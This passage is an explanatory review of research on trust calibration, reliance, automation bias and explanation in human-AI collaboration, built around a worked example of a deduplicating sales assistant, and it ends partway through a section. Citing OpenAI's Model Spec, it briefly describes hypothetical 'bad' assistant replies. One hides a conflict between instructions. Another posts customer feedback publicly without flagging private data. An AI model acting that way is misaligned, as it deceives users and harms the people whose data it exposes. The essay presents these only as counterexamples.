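# Explanation and trust calibration in human-AI collaboration

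## Systems that carry out instructions and systems that explain themselves

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worked on the problem since the 1980s, when the machines were mostly autopilots and plant controllers. It now comes up whenever someone asks a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) a question or gives it a task. The person has to decide whether to accept the result, and often cannot tell from the result alone. An explanation from the system might help, depending on what kind of explanation it is and what the person does with it.

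### One task, done two ways

A sales manager asks an AI assistant to remove the duplicate customers from a list of 4,000. One version of the assistant deletes 312 rows and returns the cleaned list. Another version does the same but adds a note explaining that it treated two rows as one customer if they shared an email address, or both a name and a phone number. The assistant also reports in the note that 12 deletions were doubtful, because the name and phone number matched but the email addresses did not, and that it left alone 40 rows that had neither an email address nor a phone number.

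The two files are identical. If one of the twelve doubtful rows belonged to a father who shares a name and a landline with his son, both files are missing a customer. But the note lets the manager check just twelve pairs of rows. Without it, she would have to go through 312 deletions or accept them unchecked. Finding out whether the output is right takes her much less time and effort with the note, at least if the mistakes really are among the twelve.

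The first version behaves as an instruction-following system, which carries out what it is told and returns the result without giving reasons, limits or doubts. The second behaves as an explaining system, which also tells its user why it gave an output or took an action, what it relied on and where it may be wrong. The same language model can behave in either way. Anthropic's *output styles* page describes a setting that lets users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, switch between the two. In the Concise style, the model opens with the result and leaves out the step-by-step narration. In the Explanatory style, it does the task in the default way and adds short blocks explaining its choices. Even the Concise style keeps error reports, security warnings and confirmations of destructive actions at full length, so it is not a pure instruction-following system.

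OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, uses pairs of good and bad replies to show when a model should explain itself. In one case, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. A reply that gives only the distance in kilometres counts as a violation because it hides the conflict between the two instructions. The approved reply gives the same figure and mentions that the model can't answer in miles. In another case, a user asks the model to analyse customer feedback through an outside service and post a summary on a public blog. The bad reply does this without raising any concerns. The good reply points out that the feedback may contain private information, proposes to remove identifying details and show the user a draft, and asks whether that sounds right. This explanation comes before the action,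 while the user can still stop it. The examples are targets that OpenAI sets for its models, not evidence of how often the models meet them.

The contrast is much older than language models. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) imagines one captain who hands control of a plane to an autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer. For both captains, the flying is now automated. But a first officer who had to keep correcting the plane's balance would probably mention it, whereas the autopilot would make the corrections without telling anyone. One of the real flights Norman had in mind was a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. On another flight, a plane was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept it balanced without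 alerting the crew. They found the leak because the second officer mentioned an odd gauge reading, which he did not understand himself.

Norman concluded that the problem was missing feedback, not automation itself. A thought experiment and a few incidents are thin support for a general claim, and one of his own cases shows that people also fail to give feedback. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after the captain had stopped responding to his first officer. The captain was incapacitated, possibly dead, but he rarely answered anyway, so the first officer noticed nothing unusual. Norman also admitted that nobody yet knew how to present feedback well. The usual method, an alarm on every instrument, had produced so many unreliable alarms that they had become a problem themselves. The sales assistant could fail in the same way if its note marked 200 of the 312 deletions as doubtful,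 since that would be little more useful than no note.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an "agent" will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Their "agent" can be a machine or another person, whereas current writing on AI usually uses the word for a system that takes a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, to complete a task. Trust is needed only when there is both uncertainty and a risk of harm. If the manager could see at a glance that the list was right, or if nobody was ever going to use it, she would not need to trust it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 publications, adopt the same definition and also stress these two conditions.

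Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour: accepting the system's output or letting it act. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on, or finds that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a manager whose mailing goes out in ten minutes may upload a list that she does not trust at all. So a researcher cannot infer trust from behaviour alone, or predict behaviour from a questionnaire about trust.

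Wischnewski and colleagues observe that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance. On their account, people rely on objects but trust only what they credit with intentions, which is why failed trust feels like betrayal. Users often do treat automated systems as if they had intentions. This distinction may well be closer to ordinary speech than Lee and See's, which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Lee and See's is easier to use in an experiment, because a researcher can ask about the attitude and observe the behaviour.

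How people rely on a system depends on the job. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish cooperation, in which the system offers information or advice that the user may follow or reject, from delegation, in which the system operates largely without the user. When the assistant only proposes deletions, the manager can decide whether to rely on it for each row. If it edits the live customer database, she has already relied on it for every change by the time she sees the result.

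Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. If nine of the twelve doubtful deletions were correct and three were mistakes, a manager who accepts all twelve overrelies three times, and one who restores all twelve rows underrelies nine times. Neither has told the good deletions from the bad, and a remedy that only makes people more suspicious would lead the first manager to act like the second. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that *appropriate* reliance requires avoiding both errors.

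A manager can get good results without relying on a system appropriately. If 297 of the other 300 deletions, those based on a shared email address, were also correct, a manager who accepted the whole file without opening it would be right 306 times out of 312, or about 98 percent of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, regards this sort of success as mere compliance with an accurate system. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

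That works well for deletions, which are either right or wrong, but less well for outputs that are wrong by degrees. A sales forecast that misses by 5 percent is incorrect, but the manager is still better off using it if her own guess would have missed by 20 percent. A broader definition that covers both cases is that appropriate reliance means relying on the system where it is better than one's own judgement and not where it is worse.

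Older research calls these failures misuse and disuse. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by repeated false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

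### How well trust fits a system

Misuse and disuse depend partly on how well a person's trust matches the machine's capabilities. Lee and See describe this match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is how closely trust in a system matches the system's capability. Lee and See plot trust against capability on a graph. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust), and falls short of it below (distrust). The sales assistant is right about 98 percent of the time, so a manager who expects about six mistakes in 312 deletions is well calibrated. A colleague who expects none overtrusts the assistant, and one who expects a hundred distrusts it.

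Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. The assistant is right in 99 percent of the deletions based on a shared email address but in only nine of the twelve doubtful ones, or 75 percent. A manager who is 98 percent confident about every row has the average right, but her confidence doesn't help her decide which rows to check. In Lee and See's terms, a large range of capability has mapped onto a small range of trust.

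Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to particular functions or circumstances. With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular functions to different degrees. The assistant may also correct postcodes, which it does well, and fill in missing job titles, which it largely guesses. A manager who thinks of it as "good with lists" will accept the job titles too. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust changes with the moment and circumstances. Next month's list may come from an office that writes family names first, and the assistant may suddenly get worse at matching names. A manager who bases trust on the long-run record would miss the change.

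With only the file, the manager can form a view of the assistant as a whole and revise it if something goes wrong, but she can do little else. The note groups the deletions by the rule behind them and marks the doubtful ones, which is the information she needs for her trust to have resolution and specificity. However, in the numbers above, only three of the six mistakes are among the twelve doubtful rows. The other three are among the 300 that the note presents as safe, perhaps because two colleagues share an office email address. A manager who carefully checks only the twelve will catch half of the mistakes.

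### Four things called "explanation"

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as any evidence, support or reasoning that bears on what a system produced or on how it works. The definition is deliberately broad, so people who ask for explanations may be asking for quite different things, and at least four are worth distinguishing.

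People often want reasons for an answer, such as "These two rows are the same customer, because the name and phone number match." A reason like this can support the conclusion well even if the assistant never used it to reach that conclusion. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" to mean this kind of reason, and note that language models rarely answer without one. They suggest that this is because people like longer replies and developers train models on human preferences. If so, models give reasons partly because readers enjoy them, whether or not the reasons help anyone spot a mistake.

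A reason that supports an answer can differ from an account of how the system produced it. Suppose the assistant compared only the first ten characters of each email address. It could still have deleted the right row and given a sound reason, even though it relied on a crude shortcut. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually determined the output. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from decision accuracy, because an explanation can be false even when the output is correct, or true when the output is wrong. A sound reason helps the manager judge one deletion, but a true account of the shortcut would let her work out which other rows the assistant had handled wrongly.

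She may prefer evidence she can check herself, such as the two original rows side by side or each customer's order history. For a factual question, the equivalent is a link to a source. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sources could count as part of an explanation, but they treat the two separately. Their experiment with 308 participants supports this choice, because explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

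The last item is the statement of limits, which Phillips and colleagues illustrate with a program that identifies birds. If given a picture of an apple, which is outside its task, the program should reply that it can find no bird. A blurred picture of a bird is within its task but leaves it too little confidence, so it should reply that the image is too poor to identify the species. The sales note includes both kinds of limit, in the 40 rows that the assistant had no means of comparing and the twelve that it compared without much confidence. By the report's standard, though, the assistant should have held back on the twelve instead of deleting them.

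A single reply can mix all four, and a user who needs one may get another. The sales note gives a rule and some limits but no evidence for any particular row, though the manager can ask for more. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way exchange about its own explanations. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, participants were already doing something close to this, asking ChatGPT for sources or a step-by-step version and challenging its answers. But more detail is not always better. Phillips and colleagues point out that an accurate explanation can be useless to someone without the training to follow it.

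### From output to revised trust

Lee and See describe trust as a loop in which information about the automation shapes beliefs, beliefs shape trust, trust guides reliance, and the automation's subsequent behaviour provides new information. When a system explains itself, the sequence has six stages: output, explanation, judgement, reliance, outcome and revised trust.

For the sales manager, the output is the cleaned list and the explanation is the note. Her judgement is her assessment of both, perhaps after opening a few of the doubtful pairs. She relies on the assistant when she uploads the list. She learns the outcome two weeks later, when the father rings to ask why his catalogue has stopped coming. From then on she trusts the assistant a little less, either with names or with everything.

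The order can vary. In OpenAI's example of the blog post, the explanation comes before the action. The loop can also break if the father never rings, because the manager then has no outcome to learn from. She will start next month's list with as much trust as before, or more.

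## How trust in a machine forms and turns into reliance

The sales manager probably had some trust in her assistant before she saw its first cleaned list, if only because a colleague had praised it. Her trust then changed with the note, the list and the father's phone call. Researchers have tested most links in the loop that Lee and See describe, usually in simulated factories and cockpits and often with students as operators. The results show fairly well how people come to rely on a machine that does one job, but only part of this evidence applies to a language model, which does thousands.

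### What people know about a machine

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether that suits the task. Purpose is what its designers built it for. The sales manager has performance information if last month's list turned out well, process information if she has read the matching rule in the note, and purpose information if she knows the developer designed the assistant for customer records. She has to judge an instruction-following system mostly by its performance, while an explaining system also gives her information about process.

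People infer what they haven't observed about a machine. A manager who finds the matching rule sensible will expect good results before she has seen any, and one who has seen good results will assume that the method is sound. Either inference can be wrong. For example, an assistant that compares only the first ten characters of each email address might cause no noticeable problems for months. Lee and See conclude that trust is sturdier when it has several bases than when it has only one. A manager who understands the rule can trace a bad deletion to it and keep trusting the rest of the assistant's work, but one who knows only the track record can't tell how much of the other work is affected.

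It is less clear whether these kinds of information matter in a fixed order. Between people, trust often begins with predictability and ends in something like faith. Muir and Moray (1996) reported the reverse among operators of a simulated pasteurization plant, who started with faith in the automation. Lee and See attributed this to the instructions, which told operators what the automation was for when they had hardly seen it work. However, when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See's more general claim, that people build trust from whatever information they have at the time, does not depend on the order.

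People can reason from evidence about how much to trust a machine, but Lee and See think that they often put it into a familiar category or go by its reputation. They also think that feelings influence this reasoning more than the reasoning influences the feelings. In one experiment in their review, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the number of false alarms counteracted the effect.

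Trust is one of several influences on what a person intends to do, along with workload and risk. Some operators also accept worse results for a while to learn how a machine behaves, as the manager might by running the assistant on a copy of the list. Lee and See consider another influence particularly important: how well people think they could do the job themselves.

### Trust and self-confidence

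*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could use each of the plant's three automatic controllers or do its work by hand. Over repeated trials, some with faults, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

Lee and his supervisor Moray reported in 1994 that the two ratings together tracked what the operators did. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to work by hand, and those with low self-confidence tended to leave the controllers on. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. Because the model includes the personal biases, the fit is not due to trust and self-confidence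 alone. In a further experiment, these biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

Put simply, the finding is that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Suppose the manager rates both out of ten. For matching English names, she gives the assistant 7 and herself 9, so she does the work by hand. For Hungarian names, she trusts the assistant less, giving it 5, but she lets it do the work because she gives herself only 2.

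People can judge a machine correctly and still rely on it at the wrong times because they have misjudged their own ability. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another experiment, on car navigation, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. If users of language models behave the same way, someone who asks about a subject she knows nothing about will tend to accept the model's answer because she has little confidence in her own, even though she is also the person least able to notice when the model is wrong.

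### How the loop feeds itself

People learn about a system by using it, so a person who stops using it will not notice if it gets better. In Lee and Moray's experiments, trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable again. Lee and See suggest this was partly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see what the automation would have done.

Distrust keeps people from learning how well a machine works mainly when the machine carries out actions. An operator can't see how well a pump controller works while it is off, but can ignore an aid that highlights possible targets and still watch how often it is right. Similarly, a sceptical sales manager can compare an assistant's deletions with her own if it only proposes them. If it works directly on the customer database and she blocks its access, she has nothing to compare.

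High trust can also cut operators off from information about the automation. In the last of Lee's experiments, operators monitored the automation less often when they trusted it. Lee and See point out that trust may then keep growing despite occasional faults.

Small initial differences in trust can therefore become large ones. Two managers might trust the assistant almost equally, but only one trusts it enough to try it. That manager sees a run of good lists and starts using it for everything, while the other never sees one and keeps working by hand. Lee and See think this kind of feedback helps explain why some operators of the same plant settled into fully automatic control and others into fully manual control.

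Trust also takes time to change. In Lee's first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the pattern as exponential, with the largest effect immediately and smaller effects afterwards. For example, if a hypothetical fault lowers an operator's trust by ten points and each further trial leaves 60 percent of the remaining loss, trust is still down six points after one trial, 3.6 after two and about two after three. The operator may therefore still be avoiding the machine after it has been repaired. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until the operator understands the fault and learns to work around it.

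### What an error does to trust

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. That explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

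This is an early reason for caution about explanations. Knowing why an aid makes errors makes each error less surprising, but it doesn't necessarily help a student tell whether the aid is wrong about the slide in front of her. It might lead her to forgive a bad aid as easily as a good one. The sales manager's note is more useful for spotting possible errors because it marks twelve specific deletions as doubtful.

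Explaining a fault can be valuable if it lets people correct for it. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. People also relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. This can be sensible. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, an operator can subtract two degrees. But relying on a machine because its fault has been explained is a mistake if the explanation doesn't let people correct for the fault.

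The timing of errors also affects trust. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (Sanchez, 2006) found that, in a simulation of an agricultural vehicle, recent errors by a collision-avoidance system lowered people's trust and their estimates of its reliability more than earlier errors did. Older adults also adapted to the system, but took longer. People who judge a machine by its last few outputs may mistake a chance run of errors for a decline in reliability.

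Errors on easy cases damage trust more than errors on difficult ones. In two target-detection experiments, some people used an aid that failed on targets they could easily find themselves, while others used one that failed only on difficult targets. When targets were difficult, the first group trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more often, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. People seem to have assumed that a machine that fails at something easy must be even worse at something hard. That is a reasonable assumption about a human colleague, but targets that were harder for people were not always harder for the aid.

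### Complacency and automation bias

A machine that rarely fails creates the opposite problem, because people stop checking it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the plane's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the experimenters measured how many of those the participants caught. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed.

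When monitoring the systems was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. People who missed failures while doing other tasks were evidently able to detect them, but had given their attention to those tasks. Lee and See report that later experiments found the same with experienced pilots and with rarer failures. Ten minutes of monitoring by hand midway through a session improved detection afterwards.

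"Complacency" may be an unfair name for this. Someone with three jobs to do may be right to spend little time checking a machine that seldom fails, even though she will then miss some failures. The effect doesn't look like a character flaw, either. In another experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 percent of failures when the machine's reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low.

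Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and overlook evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on the map. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced them. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were.

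The aid did not announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The aid was worth having, because students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. It led to about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve on which it failed. Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the results should set off alarm bells about modern cockpits, but that warning is based on the twelve failures.

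How little the students added is more worrying. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who followed every recommendation would have scored 88. The students as a group scored less than one point higher, even though they had perfectly accurate instruments.

Overtrust does not explain this result, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed it when it was wrong. The aid was 94 percent reliable both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but the students' average estimates for both were only about 82 percent. Students who made more errors of either kind tended to agree more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. A researcher who had asked them only how reliable the aid was might have concluded that they needed to trust it more.

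Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not help, although the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Training that described the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed, from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59. It had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

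Professional pilots also relied too much on automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors, though this correlation can't show that the feeling caused the checking. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who misremembers the evidence this way is unlikely to learn from the flight that the automation was wrong.

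### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge traced such problems to how designers divide the work. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching a machine when very little happens. Taking over is even harder because it tends to be necessary when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs manual skills that have faded from lack of use, and an understanding of the plant's current state, which someone who has not been controlling it is unlikely to have. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

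A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports much of her argument. These experiments compared lower and higher degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine does more of the work or takes over later stages of it, from gathering information to carrying out the action. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. It went with worse performance when the machine broke down and people had to take over, with an average of −0.34. (A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that performance always rose or always fell with the degree of automation.)

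The trade-off was steepest when machines went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, although not all six measured performance after a breakdown. An assistant that lists likely duplicates and shows the evidence for each is analysing information. If it picks the record to delete, it is choosing an action, and after a year of this the manager may no longer be very good at deciding which record to delete.

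Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so findings about one cannot simply be scaled up to the other. This is a good reason to distrust the exact correlations, but a weaker objection to Bainbridge's point about practice, which depends on people forgetting what they do not use.

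### Language models and their uneven abilities

Much of this should carry over to language models, because it concerns how people behave. They will still weigh their trust in a model against their confidence in themselves, stop learning about models they don't use, and look less closely at ones that are nearly always right. When one controller failed in the pasteurization experiments, operators lost trust in that controller but not in others that worked independently. But a language model has no separate controllers, so users have to decide which other tasks they should trust it less on after it fails at one. The experiments on easy errors suggest that they will judge this by what is easy for them.

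Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show why this is a poor guide in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that should be easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into sets of four close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools. On a single try, the top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers. By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, and the best reached 92.4 percent.

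If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row with a probability of 0.97 to the power of 16, or about 61 percent. The actual figure is higher because many errors recur on the same questions. A user could in principle learn to expect a recurring error, but it may be hard to predict. In most of the question groups where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it failed on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Someone who had tested the model only on those three would have had good reason to trust it on the fourth.

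The models also tended to do worse on the types of question that people found easier. Across 19 types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest skills, and 73 percent of all the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. A user may underrely on a model if she stops asking it about logic after seeing it miscount the mugs in an image, or overrely on it if she accepts its count because its logic impressed her.

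These numbers are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. That selection may also exaggerate the contrast between people and models. Human volunteers, who answered one question from each group once, were right 90.8 percent of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try. The study did not test how users respond to such errors, so the prediction that a mistake on an easy task will discourage people from using a model for tasks it does well still rests on the older experiments with simpler aids.

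How easily people can check a machine's answer also varies. The students in Skitka's study could test the aid's instructions by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, but often they didn't. Someone who asks a model about a photograph can look at the photograph, but someone who asks about tax law has to find and understand the relevant rule, which may take more time than the question seemed to be worth.

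## Measuring whether people rely on a system at the right times

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the system's advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that this rate reveals little about whether people rely on the system at the right times. Suppose a system is right in two thirds of cases, and a person agrees with it in two thirds of cases. She is right every time if she rejects only the wrong advice, but just a third of the time if she rejects only right advice.

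Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is a more informative measure, but it can improve for two different reasons. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an intervention can raise accuracy just by making people accept more advice, as long as the system is usually right. People then also accept more of its mistakes. Another intervention might raise accuracy by the same amount by helping people tell right advice from wrong.

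*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people assessed used-car prices with help from an AI that looked at both photos and specifications. People followed the AI more often when the display showed that the AI's assessments of the photos and specifications agreed, but they became no better at spotting its errors. Its advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

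### Two ratios

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) separate these effects by asking people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. The sales manager, for example, would decide whether two records belong to the same customer, look at the assistant's verdict, and decide again.

Relative AI reliance is the rate at which a person switches to the assistant's advice when her first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Someone with perfect judgement would score 1 on both. The ratios leave out cases in which she and the assistant agreed from the start, because her final answer then can't show which of the two she relied on.

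Each ratio is misleading on its own. A person who always switches to the AI's advice scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance. In a less extreme case, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance when explanations included examples.

The sum of the two ratios indicates whether people can tell right advice from wrong. If they can't, the sum is about 1, however often they switch. For example, someone who switches in 30 percent of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will score about 0.3 and 0.7. A higher sum means people can tell the difference to some extent.

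In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw advice without explanations were right 55.5 percent of the time before the advice and 53.9 percent after it. When the advice was wrong, they kept their first answer in 72 percent of cases, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But they also kept it in 70 percent of cases when the advice was right. The ratios for resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice add up to 1.01, so these participants may simply have been reluctant to change their minds.

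Schoeffer and colleagues note two drawbacks of asking people for an answer before showing them the system's advice. In many real settings, people see the advice straight away, and those who have already given an answer may stick to it just because they have committed to it.

### One hundred pairs of records

Suppose the manager and the assistant each judge 100 difficult pairs of records as "same customer" or "different customers". The assistant is right on 80 pairs, and the manager's first answer is right on 60. Both are right on 48 pairs, only the assistant on 32, only the manager on 12, and neither on 8. The manager keeps her first answer when the assistant agrees with it.

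| What the manager does | Switches to right advice | Holds firm against wrong advice | Final agreement with the assistant | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees advice without an explanation | 24 of 32 | 3 of 12 | 89 | 75 |
| Sees an explanation that raises agreement everywhere | 30 of 32 | 1 of 12 | 97 | 79 |
| Sees an explanation that improves discrimination | 24 of 32 | 9 of 12 | 83 | 81 |
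| Accepts all advice | 32 of 32 | 0 of 12 | 100 | 80 |
| Selects perfectly | 32 of 32 | 12 of 12 | 88 | 92 |

Without an explanation, she gets 75 pairs right, 15 more than on her own but five fewer than if she had accepted everything. Her ratios are 0.75 and 0.25, so she is no better than chance at telling when to switch. You can't see this from her agreement rate, because it is almost the same as it would be with perfect selection.

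An explanation that makes all the advice more convincing raises her score to 79. She corrects six more of her own mistakes but accepts two of the assistant's that she would otherwise have caught. This is an improvement if all mistakes are equally harmful, but a loss if accepting a wrong verdict is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

The other explanation doesn't change how often she switches to right advice, but she now keeps her own answer on nine of the twelve pairs where she was right and the assistant was wrong. She scores 81, higher than the 60 she scores alone and the assistant's 80. This is called complementary performance, which means that the person and system together do better than either does alone.

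The advantage of better discrimination is clearer if the assistant gets worse. Suppose a new version reverses the earlier counts, so that only the manager is right on 32 pairs and only the assistant is right on 12. If she switches and holds firm at the same rates as before, she gets 80 right answers on her own, about 62 with the explanation that raises agreement, and 81 with the explanation that improves discrimination.

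*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure, error recovery, as the share of the system's wrong answers that a person rejects and replaces with the right one. Unlike relative self-reliance, it doesn't require a first answer, and it counts cases in which the person would also have been wrong. The manager recovers from 3 of the assistant's 20 errors without an explanation, 1 with the explanation that raises agreement, and 9 with the one that improves discrimination. In one of the paper's experiments, people answered logic questions with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Those who saw only its answers accepted 62.5 percent of the right ones and recovered from 27.5 percent of the wrong ones.

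Schemmer and colleagues go further and make complementary performance their test of appropriate reliance. The test is demanding in that the manager who scores 75 fails it even though the assistant has helped her a great deal. It is also lenient, because the manager who scores 81 passes despite rejecting correct advice eight times and accepting wrong advice on three pairs where her own answer was right.

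*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the performance people lose through how often they rely on a system from the performance they lose through when they rely on it. Without an explanation, the manager follows the assistant in 33 of their 44 disagreements. Perfect selection would mean following it in 32, so she relies on it almost exactly as often as she should. If she had chosen the best 33 occasions, she would have scored 91, one short of perfect selection. She actually falls 17 short, and the other 16 are due to following the assistant on the wrong occasions. The framework's own benchmark is less demanding than perfect selection, because it is based on what a rational person could achieve with the information available.

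Perfect selection is still a useful ceiling when advice comes as a single message. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed data from 1,621 people who received AI advice and explanations but could not reply. They achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain that perfect selection would have given. But in conversations with language models, the most skilled users exceeded this kind of ceiling on questions that both they and the model would probably have got wrong alone. By asking the assistant questions, the manager might likewise solve some of the eight pairs that the two ratios leave out.

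### Counting the same evidence twice

So far, the manager either accepts the advice or rejects it. She might instead weigh it together with her own evidence, but if she and the assistant are looking at the same things, she can count the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who makes this mistake.

In the model, the worker and the AI each have some clues about a yes-or-no question. The worker's clues add up to a number that is positive if they favour yes, negative if they favour no, and larger the stronger they are. (Technically, it is a log-likelihood ratio.) The AI's clues add up to another such number. In the simplest version, the worker bases her answer on the sign of this total:

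*own evidence + trust × AI's evidence*

With a trust weight of 1, this is the best possible rule if all the AI's clues are new to her. If she already has some of them, she counts those clues twice, a mistake Kong and colleagues call correlation neglect.

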